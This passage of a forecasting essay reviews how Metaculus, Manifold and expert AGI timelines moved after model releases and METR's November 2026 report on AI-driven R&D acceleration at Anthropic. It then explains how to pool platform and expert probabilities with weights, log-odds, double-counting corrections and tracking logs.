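| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 |
| Autumn 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | 1.1 |

The median moved almost 14 months later between the July 2025 and June 2026 copies from Metaculus. Because 11 months had passed and the date had stayed roughly two years away throughout, the passage of time accounts for most of that delay. It doesn't account for the fall to September 2027, which appears between the same two copies as the fall on the "general" question.

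### Responses to three waves of new models

The largest change happened before any of these copies. In July 2023, The Decoder reported that the "weakly general" median was about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those dates, but the forecasts for Olympiad gold had already shortened by 14 years in the year to July 2022, before either was released. If the AGI question followed the same pattern, a window around ChatGPT's launch would miss much of the shortening.

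Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in late 2024 and spread during 2025. The "general" median moved 27 months later between February and August 2025, even though companies released several stronger models in that time.

GPT-5 is the release that best fits an event window. OpenAI launched it on 7 August 2025, and two days later Metaculus listed a median of July 2032. Twelve weeks after that, the median was June 2033, a shift of 11 months, or about eight after subtracting the time that had passed. The two copies with 650 comments also differ by eight months, so the change could easily be ordinary movement.

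It does at least point the same way as the most detailed expert reaction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reviewed his timelines 13 days after the launch. He had thought that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by then if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. That hadn't happened. METR's time horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. He considered this somewhat faster than the historical rate, but saw no very large jumps. Forecasters who had given some weight to very rapid progress in 2025 had a good reason to move their dates later, even though the new models were better.

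Forecasts responded differently to the coding agents of winter 2025 to 2026. In the AI Futures Project's revision of 2 April, eight weeks after Opus 4.6 came out, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder by about 18 months. The median on Metaculus's "general" question had shifted earlier by only two months between the end of October and late February. This smaller shift may reflect the question's robotics test, which better coding agents help with only indirectly.

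These dates only weakly support the claim by Sarma and colleagues. The copies are too far apart to show what happened in the first day or week after any release, and a quick move that soon reversed would not appear in them. They show that the median can stay nearly still through a run of important releases, and that it can move by more than two years within a few months. The fall in mid-2026 might have been a rapid response to something, but the copies don't show what.

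Manifold's record is even harder to interpret. Saved copies of *AGI When?*, its market on when an AI will pass a demanding Turing test, show an expected year of 2031 on 8 April 2025 and 2034 on 18 May. Total trading rose only from 970,000 to 980,000 mana over those 40 days. A three-year shift on so little trading is poor evidence that the crowd had changed its mind.

A copy of the page from December 2025 gives 2032, but it lists a total of only 650,000 mana. If that is the same running total, which can only grow, the page must date from before April. In May 2026 the expected year on Manifold was 2046. AI agents were improving rapidly during this period, so a delay of 12 years looks bizarre as a forecast of technology. One possible explanation comes from a trader who wrote on Manifold two months earlier that they had sold their shares because somebody would have to bother to run the test,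 and because developers build their models not to pass as human. Such doubts could move the displayed year a long way because it is an average, but it is unclear whether they caused the jump.

### METR's report of November 2026

The most important AI news of late 2026 for timelines was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how the company was using its models, published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

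METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's index, which combines benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

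METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than replacing them. It also found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

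Some of the more striking numbers deserve little weight. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this very weak evidence, since people had answered quickly and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the doubling look larger than it was. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

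Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for other developers. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

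Financial incentives are a reason for some caution here. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was about to go public, and investors might welcome evidence of faster progress. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models. NDTV also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, part of the news used to measure response times was almost four months old when it was published.

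### Five days to a new forecast

The AI Futures Project responded on 10 November. All its forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been the end of 2028, and Lifland's had been around 2030.

Their reasoning starts by separating AI's contribution from everything else. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone has raised the pace to

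$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times its old level. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their own model had not expected it. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

They then estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
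|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

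In the last method, the group used the model to simulate many possible futures and discarded every run that didn't reach the speed-up METR had reported. The remaining runs tend to have unusually capable AI researchers already, so they reach the milestone early. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because runs that match both figures grow more slowly.

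A filter like this treats METR's estimate as exact. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at 1.24, and the filter would select very different runs.

There is also a puzzle about how far the forecasters should have moved. Suppose that someone fully trusted the old model and gave the speed-up a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. (These two figures are invented.) After the report, the chance that the speed-up is real would be

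$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.6}{0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 20\%$$

That is a large increase, but the person would still think METR was probably wrong. To accept METR's figure as the central estimate, as the AI Futures Project did, a forecaster has to trust METR much more or the old model much less. The group took the surprise partly as a sign that its model was wrong. It looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. It also relied on other evidence, although it called METR's report the biggest influence.

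Paul Christiano revised his forecast at about the same time. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. He cited METR's estimate and the hundreds of mathematical results that the newest models had produced in about a month. The mathematical results, at least, don't depend on Anthropic's redacted data. Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but was speaking for himself, also called for companies to pause part of their work.

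### Were these updates overdue?

Mowshowitz thought the new dates were better than the old ones but accused people of "fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months, and he asked what anyone had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find. Forecasters who expected METR to confirm what the companies were saying should have revised their dates before it did, under the previous section's rule about predictable revisions.

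The published record offers him some support. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5. In the documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's public figure rose from there to 1.9 mainly because it included unreleased models. Anyone who already believed the 1.7 estimate would have learned little from the headline number.

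There were earlier hints. Anthropic had announced that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed.

A doubling of researchers' output is not a doubling of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a model by Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses,

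$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for research. Doubling $L$ alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast. Anyone who accepted both Kwa's calculation and this formula in July had reason to expect a speed-up of roughly 1.5, well above what most forecasters seem to have assumed. Greenblatt himself had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

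The earlier evidence could also be explained without an acceleration. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which had grown 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate would rise even if neither company's growth rate did.

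It was also reasonable to trust METR more than a company's description of its own product. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its report did more than repeat what its staff already believed. It is fair to criticize forecasters for responding late if they ignored the companies' figures altogether, but less so if they discounted those figures and waited for an independent evaluation.

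Forecasters can avoid this argument by saying in advance what result would change their timelines, as Greenblatt did. In April 2026, he wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold increase in labour productivity would make him radically shorten his timelines, but that he thought it very unlikely to be real. Under his formula, the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report corresponds to labour that is 2.6 times as productive, which is a large increase but smaller than the fourfold one he had named.

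Mowshowitz also warned that some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a serious possibility. His own update was small because he had made the larger one earlier. The two complaints are consistent, because people who ignore a series of moderate signals can overreact to the one that finally persuades them.

### The sceptics' case

The sceptics mostly accept that Anthropic has sped up, but they dispute the cause or how much the speed-up matters. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a separate input. When Tadepalli accounts for it, his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

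His formula shows why. If computing power for research were twice what the earlier trend implied (an invented figure), that alone would make progress $2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$ times as fast. Other causes would then account for a factor of only about 1.39 in a 1.9-fold acceleration, so the extra computing power would explain roughly half of it. This matters for forecasts because a speed-up that comes from spending continues only while the spending keeps growing. Without that growth, AI has to improve research enough by itself to sustain the acceleration.

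Naam cites a similar analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and a company catching up can improve faster than the frontier.

His main objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does in practice. After he adjusts for faulty instructions and tools, models doing real work inside the companies succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons that people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from how tasks are timed, since METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and an expert in the area can be up to ten times as fast.

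A constant 33-fold gap would also delay a forecast by less than two years, because it amounts to about five doublings, which take 20 months if time horizons double every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the real-world figures are also growing more slowly than the benchmark ones. At OpenAI, they rose much less between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the gap will widen and no fixed correction will be enough. However, five months is a short period, and OpenAI's tasks are weak evidence about Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data.

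### Did the platforms move in November?

The archived copies are not enough to compare the AI Futures Project's rapid response with the crowd's. The latest Metaculus figures are from July, the latest Manifold copy of *AGI When?* is from May, and there is no dated pair of Kalshi prices from before and after 5 November.

Anyone can fill this gap for Metaculus by using the chart on the question page to find the forecasts for 4 November, 6 November, 12 November and 5 December 2026, and 5 February 2027. The one-week window also includes the AI Futures Project's new forecast and Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2, and the one-month window includes Christiano's interview. A move on 6 November would suggest that forecasters were responding to METR's report, but a move two weeks later could have several causes.

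Forecasts might move only slightly even if forecasters had noticed the news. METR's report was about Anthropic, while the Kalshi contract pays only if OpenAI announces AGI. Manifold's market depends on someone organising a Turing test, which faster AI research doesn't make more likely. Faster research should matter more to Metaculus's "general" question, since AI that speeds up research might eventually speed up robotics too, but the effect would be indirect.

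### Telling a fast response from an accurate one

A platform can react within hours and still be wrong. Suppose one crowd moves its AGI date 18 months earlier in the week after a release, then reverses 15 months of that shift by the end of the third month. Another crowd moves its date two months earlier in the first week and a total of six months earlier by the third month. The first crowd reacted faster, but most of its reaction may have been excitement.

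A single reversal doesn't prove that, because bad news may have arrived in the meantime. Over many releases, a simple regression can detect the pattern:

$$\text{later change} = a + b \times \text{first-week change} + \text{error}$$

Both changes should be measured in the probability of arrival by a fixed date. If the crowd responds correctly, its first move doesn't predict its next one, and $b$ is about zero. A value of −0.5 would mean half of a typical first move later disappears, a sign of overreaction. A positive value would mean the crowd moves in the right direction but too slowly. The estimate needs dozens of releases, and releases close together count as one.

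Even a lasting change in a forecast could be a mistake. Timelines shortened in 2022 and 2023, which put the "weakly general" median at January 2026, and that date passed without the question resolving. The crowd had given only a 50% chance of arrival by then, so this doesn't prove the forecast was wrong, but it also doesn't show that the quick change was right. To test accuracy directly, a reader can use questions that have since resolved to compare the Brier scores of forecasts just before and just after each release. If a release moved a forecast from 30% to 50%, the score improved from 0.49 to 0.25 if the event then happened and worsened from 0.09 to 0.25 if it didn't.

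The forecasts of November 2026 will be unusually quick to check. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027, someone who gave that a 60% chance will get a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better, and someone who stayed at 20% will get 0.64. If it doesn't arrive by then, they will get 0.36 and 0.04. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumed that neither governments nor companies would slow development, so if either does before then, the outcome won't count for or against it.

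## Combining platform forecasts with expert revisions

A reader who has checked a platform's forecast and an expert's revision may find them far apart. Most of the work in combining them is making sure, before averaging, that both describe the same event and that neither already incorporates the other.

1. **Choose one event and one date.** An example is "a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028". As when comparing revisions, a probability for a fixed date is easier to work with than a median year.
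2. **Translate each source to that event.** If the platform asks about a different milestone, estimate how likely the chosen event is if the platform's question resolves by the date, and how likely it is if the question doesn't.
3. **Adjust for known distortions.** Correct only for those with a clear direction. If the direction is unclear, as with a market price that could sit anywhere in a wide no-trade range, use a range of probabilities instead of one.
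4. **Remove double counting.** Find out whether the platform's users moved because they had read the expert.
5. **Set the weights.** Write them down before calculating the answer.
6. **Pool the probabilities.**
7. **Change the weights and the guesses.** See how far the answer moves, and whether that would change any decision.

### Translating two forecasts to one event

The Superhuman AI Researcher is the AI Futures Project's milestone for AI that can replace a company's human researchers. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

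Suppose a platform gives its AGI question, which includes a robotics test, a 25% chance of resolving by the end of 2028. The reader thinks that if it does, there is a 75% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by then. If it doesn't, the chance is 15%, because companies could automate research before any robot passes the test. The platform-based estimate is

$$0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.30$$

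The expert has published a probability of 72% for the same date, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. The reader puts the chance of a slowdown that would rule out the milestone by then at 10%, so the expert-based estimate is 0.9 × 72%, or about 65%. The platform's forecast doesn't need this correction because its users already have to allow for slowdowns.

The reader's 15% guess deserves the most thought, because a guess of 30% would have raised the platform-based estimate from 30% to 41%. A translated forecast is partly the reader's own, and it depends more on the reader's judgment the further the platform's question is from the chosen event.

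### Linear and log-odds pooling

A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

With a weight of 0.6 on the platform and 0.4 on the expert, it gives 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 65% = 44%.

A log-odds pool averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + w_2 \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

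The log-odds are −0.847 for 30% and 0.619 for 65%. Their weighted average is −0.261, which converts back to a probability of 43.5%.

| Weight on platform | Weight on expert | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 37% | 36.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 44% | 43.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 51% | 50.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 58% | 58.1% |

Reversing the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 changes the combined estimate by about seven percentage points, while switching between the linear and log-odds pools changes it by half a point or less. The choice of pool matters much more when one estimate is close to 0% or 100%. If the platform-based estimate were 1%, the original weights would give 27% with the linear pool and 7.5% with the log-odds pool.

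The linear pool is exactly right if one source has a sound view, the others add nothing, and the reader can't tell which source is sound. Each weight is then the probability that its source is the sound one. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that the log-odds pool can give inconsistent answers. In its example, exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds gives each event 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

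The same thing can happen with a timeline if a reader pools each year's probability separately. It is safer to pool the probability of arrival *by* each date and then subtract to get the probability for each year.

The main theoretical argument for log-odds pooling is that it gives the same answer whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are pooled. Suppose a new report should double everyone's odds. The platform-based estimate rises from 30% to 46% and the expert's from 65% to 79%, and the log-odds pool of the new estimates is 60.6%. Doubling the odds of the old pooled answer, 43.5%, also gives 60.6%. With the linear pool, updating first gives 59%, while pooling first gives 61%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, discuss this property for geometric pooling, which is the same as log-odds pooling on a yes-or-no question. They conclude that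 linear pooling can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but is harder to justify as a way of using the group's evidence.

Some practical evidence also favors log-odds. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, averaging users' log-odds gave a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.138 for averaging their probabilities. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the log-odds score to 0.116, a larger gain than switching from probabilities to log-odds. These questions covered all subjects, and each average combined dozens of people's forecasts rather than two sources.

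For two considered forecasts between about 10% and 90%, either formula will do. If one source is close to 0% or 100%, it is worth calculating both and finding out why that source is so confident. The log-odds pool moves further toward the extreme forecast, which is right if the source has good evidence and dangerous if it is careless. The linear pool limits how far one careless extreme forecast can move the result, but it can give a foolish forecast too much influence when the others are rightly close to 0%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. If nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, the average is about one in a hundred.

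### Removing double counting

Most timeline forecasters read the same evaluations and watch the same product launches, but this overlap doesn't make an average of their forecasts wrong. In the example of the report that doubled everyone's odds, both sources had used the report, and it still counted only once in the log-odds pool.

Treating agreement between forecasts as extra confirmation is a mistake when the forecasts share evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start at 10%, find independent evidence and move to 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, so the combined odds should be nine times the original odds, which gives 50%.

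With a shared starting point of 20%, the same method would combine forecasts of 30% and 65% for the Superhuman AI Researcher into 76%, which is higher than either. The result depends heavily on the starting point, and would be 44% if that were 50%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplication when people's information is entirely private, and geometric averaging when it is entirely shared. Platforms and experts fall in between, but they share so much information that averaging is the safer choice.

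Copying is harder to deal with. Suppose the platform-based estimate was 30% before the expert's revision and 40% a month later. Pooling that 40% with the expert's 65%, using the original weights, gives 50%. But if the platform moved only because its users had read the expert, the pooled estimate counts the expert's view twice, once directly and once through the platform.

The size of the error is easy to calculate. The platform has moved 10 of the 35 points towards the expert, so about 29% of its new estimate is the expert's opinion. The expert's real weight in the pool is

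$$0.4 + 0.6 \times \frac{10}{35} \approx 0.57$$

rather than 0.4. The simplest solution is to go back to the platform's number from before the revision, which gives 44% again. If that number isn't available, the reader can keep the 40% and reduce the expert's weight to 0.16, which also gives 44%.

Going back too far can discard evidence, because the platform's users may have learned something else in the same month. If half of the 10-point rise came from a new evaluation that they read for themselves, the platform's estimate without copying would be 35%. The pooled estimate is therefore 44% if the whole rise was copying, 47% if half was and 50% if none was.

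If a platform's forecast began to rise before an expert published a revision, the rise can't be a response to that revision. Users' comments also sometimes name the source that persuaded them. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that people say whether they did their own analysis, put their own numbers into somebody else's model or adopted another person's date. This would help identify adopted dates, which add no new forecast to the pool.

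This kind of borrowing is common. In an October 2022 survey about AI timelines, 91 users of two online forums most often deferred to themselves and Ajeya Cotra. Averaging the predicted dates of several such users could therefore have given Cotra's views a large hidden weight.

Some forecasters also publish a number that leaves out other people's views. One commenter on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years. The commenter usually states something close to a personal view, to avoid "deference cascades", and says that taking other experts into account would make the distribution a bit wider and the median later. The personal view is more useful for pooling, because the reader will add the other experts' forecasts anyway.

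### Setting the weights

Sarma and colleagues write that there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weight AI expertise against forecasting skill. The closest evidence they describe is an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. A crowd and a well-informed specialist did about equally well, so equal weights are a reasonable starting point.

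The table lists reasons to move away from equal weights.

| What to check | Lean on the platform | Lean on the revision | Give neither much weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Clear criteria that match the chosen event | The platform's question is badly worded or needs an irrelevant test | Both milestones are so different that the translation is mostly guesswork |
| Time left | The question should resolve within about a year | The question is years away and offers little reward for accuracy | The event is decades away |
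| Activity | Many people have updated since the last important news | The platform is stale, but the expert has responded to the news | Both forecasts are older than the news |
| Evidence | Anyone can read it | It is new and technical, and the expert explains what it changes | Both rely on one company's unpublished figures |
| Reasons | The expert gives a new date without explaining it | The expert says how much each cause contributed | The crowd moved for no visible reason and so did the expert |
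| Record | The platform has good scores on similar AI questions | The expert has a scored record on AI and the platform's is poor | Neither has scores on anything similar |

One simple convention is to give each source a starting weight of 0.5, shift 0.1 towards a source for each row that clearly favours it, and let neither weight exceed 0.8. In the worked example, two rows favour the platform, because it has many active forecasters and the evidence is public. One row favours the expert, who explains the causes of the revision. The platform therefore gets a weight of 0.6 and the expert 0.4. No study supports steps of exactly 0.1. They are meant to make the reader give reasons for the weights, and the limit of 0.8 prevents a few impressions from removing one source almost entirely.

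If several rows point to the last column, pooling won't make the forecast reliable. An average of two poor sources looks more precise than it is. It would be better to report the whole range from 30% to 65%, or add a third source that doesn't depend on either, such as a simple trend line.

Sarma and colleagues rate specific predicted years as a weak signal but the general movement towards shorter timelines as a strong one, because it appears in surveys, markets and models. These ratings describe the signals' consistency and independence, not their accuracy. A reader who trusts neither the platform forecast nor the expert estimate could still accept that the probability has risen since the last review.

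### How Epoch AI weighted its sources

In 2023, the research group Epoch AI published a review of timeline forecasts that gave each source an explicit weight. Eight staff members rated how likely each source was to be well calibrated on this problem, and the group averaged their ratings. The sources included Samotsvety, a team of forecasters chosen for strong results on Metaculus and in contests, and Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks and benefits of advanced AI.

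| Source | Average weight | Range among staff | Chance by 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 28% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 29% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 | 15% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 | 24% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2022 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 12% | 2059 |

The log-odds pool of these sources had a median of 2045 and gave a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by 2030. Several sources had published only a few points on their probability curves, so Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each set of points and read off the missing values. It warned that the fitted curves might misrepresent what the forecasters believed, and that the sources defined the milestone differently.

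The staff disagreed strongly about the weights, but that made little difference to the estimated chance of arrival by 2030. Applying each person's weights in a linear pool gives estimates between 21% and 27%. The sources' estimates ranged only from 12% to 29%, and a weighted average must fall within that range.

Epoch AI pooled five formal models separately, because their assumptions conflicted. One estimated the computing power needed to match a brain, for example, and another estimated how often researchers make important discoveries. Epoch AI used the linear pool for these models, treating each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions were right. The combined median was 2089, and Epoch AI noted that the choice of pooling method affected the result even more than the weights did. Some of the models assigned much of their probability to dates centuries away, where the two formulas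 differ most.

It is also hard to avoid double counting when weighting the five sources, because they were not fully independent. Samotsvety's members had built part of their reputation on Metaculus, so some of them may also have contributed to its crowd forecast. Cotra's personal forecast relied on her own model, which other forecasters had read.

Reusing these weights now would be a mistake. They reflect eight people's opinions of forecasts made between 2021 and early 2023, when there was very little evidence about anyone's accuracy on long-range AI questions.

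### The argument for leaving the aggregate alone

Some forecasters would use the platform's number without adjusting it for expert revisions. A crowd forecast already combines many people's views, including those of users who follow the experts. Adjusting it also requires choosing which experts to include, and people tend to choose experts who agree with them.

The choice of expert can matter more than the weights. Suppose ten equally good experts give probabilities ranging from 20% to 65% for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and the platform-based estimate is 30%. If the expert's estimate has a weight of 0.4, a reader who picks the expert with the highest estimate gets 44%, and one who picks the expert with the lowest gets 26%. Both could sincerely believe they had followed the procedure.

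Data from Metaculus also show that it is hard to pick forecasters who will outperform the crowd. In *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee selected the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best past reputations on each yes-or-no question and compared their median forecast with that of the full crowd. The selected group almost always did worse on average. A selected group of five even did worse than the rest of the crowd.

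The post connects this to the "forecast combination puzzle", in which a plain average often does better than a weighted one because weights estimated from past results are too noisy. A small group's forecast also goes out of date more easily, since a crowd of 200 receives new forecasts much more often than a group of ten.

This is a good reason not to replace the crowd with a favourite expert, but a weaker reason not to combine the two. In the same data, the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with better records, mostly beat the ordinary median. So past results are useful if the rest of the crowd stays in. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), a study based on forecasting experiments, found that crowds of elite forecasters clearly outperformed less select ones, and that this gap was substantially larger than the one between markets and polls.

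It is less clear whether AI experts belong in the elite group. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. However, the paper suggests that expertise may matter more in complex fields such as machine learning. Consistent with this, experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters did.

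Relying on the aggregate alone also has a practical problem. If no platform asks about a Superhuman AI Researcher, readers have to infer a forecast from a different question, and an expert who has studied the milestone itself can check that inference.

The best way for a reader to avoid favouring experts they agree with is to select experts by a rule that doesn't depend on what they forecast. The reader could include every named forecaster who has published a probability for the milestone in the past three months and has at least ten scored AI forecasts, then average their probabilities before pooling the result with the platform's. The reader can also test an expert's weight by imagining that the same expert had moved the date later for equally good reasons. If the reader would then have given the expert a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the weight reflects agreement rather than quality. A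 reader who can't keep to such rules would probably do better with the platform alone.

### Scenarios, triggers and a tracking log

A pooled probability of 44% leaves a 56% chance that the milestone comes later or never, so planning for only one of these outcomes would be unwise. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to build several scenarios rather than choose a single date. They recommend starting with actions useful in all of them, such as hiring technical experts and improving the evaluation of AI systems. Actions that make sense only on short or long timelines need a stated assumption and a plan for reviewing it.

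Ord applies similar reasoning to individual projects. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a book project would be finished too late to matter, which still leaves 80% of its expected value. By the same logic, a project that would be worthless if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by the end of 2028 keeps 56% of its value in the worked example, or 35% with all the weight on the expert. If the project is worth starting even at 35%, the choice of weights doesn't affect the decision. If it needs at least 50%, the choice matters, because reversing the weights lowers the figure from 56% to 49%.

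A scenario can deserve the most attention without being the most likely. The commenter on Ord's essay who estimated five years for automating AI research argues that most people should focus on short timelines, because fewer people are prepared for them and work done now can have more effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that preparing for an early arrival has downsides too, such as rushed regulation and less money for present problems. These downsides are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations they prevent.

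Triggers tell a reader when to look at the scenarios again. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either one, they say, would mean revising the assumptions behind longer timelines. Both need sharper definitions before anyone can use them. A reader's list might look like this:

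- METR reports a time horizon of at least 80 hours, or two working weeks, at a 50% success rate.
- An independent evaluator estimates that AI does more than half of the research work at a leading company.
- The platform changes its resolution criteria, or the expert changes the definition of the milestone.
- The platform-based and expert-based estimates move more than 15 points further apart.
- Three months pass without any of these. A quiet period is evidence too.

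Sarma and colleagues warn against treating triggers as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and many benchmarks that once seemed distant, and no single result led to a dramatic policy change. People argue about what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. A trigger should therefore prompt a review rather than a predetermined response. On the shortest timelines there may be little time for reviews, so some preparations have to begin before any trigger is met.

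A tracking log keeps the reviews honest. The entries below are invented, and include a short-run question so that some scores arrive early.

| Date | Event | Platform / expert | Weights | Pool | Reason | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher by end of 2028 | 30% / 65% | 0.6 / 0.4 | 44% | First entry | Due January 2029 |
| 5 December 2026 | METR reports an 80-hour time horizon by end of June 2027 | 50% / 70% | 0.6 / 0.4 | 58% | First entry | It happened: platform 0.25, expert 0.09, pool 0.18 |
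| 5 March 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher by end of 2028 | 35% / 65% | 0.6 / 0.4 | 47% | Platform rose to 40% after a new evaluation; 5 points removed for copying | Due January 2029 |

Each review gets a new row, and the old rows stay unchanged. If a milestone's definition changes, the new version needs its own series of entries, since a score for one version is of little use in judging the other. The reason recorded in each row should be specific enough for someone else to disagree with, such as "Five points removed for copying" rather than "AI seems to be speeding up".

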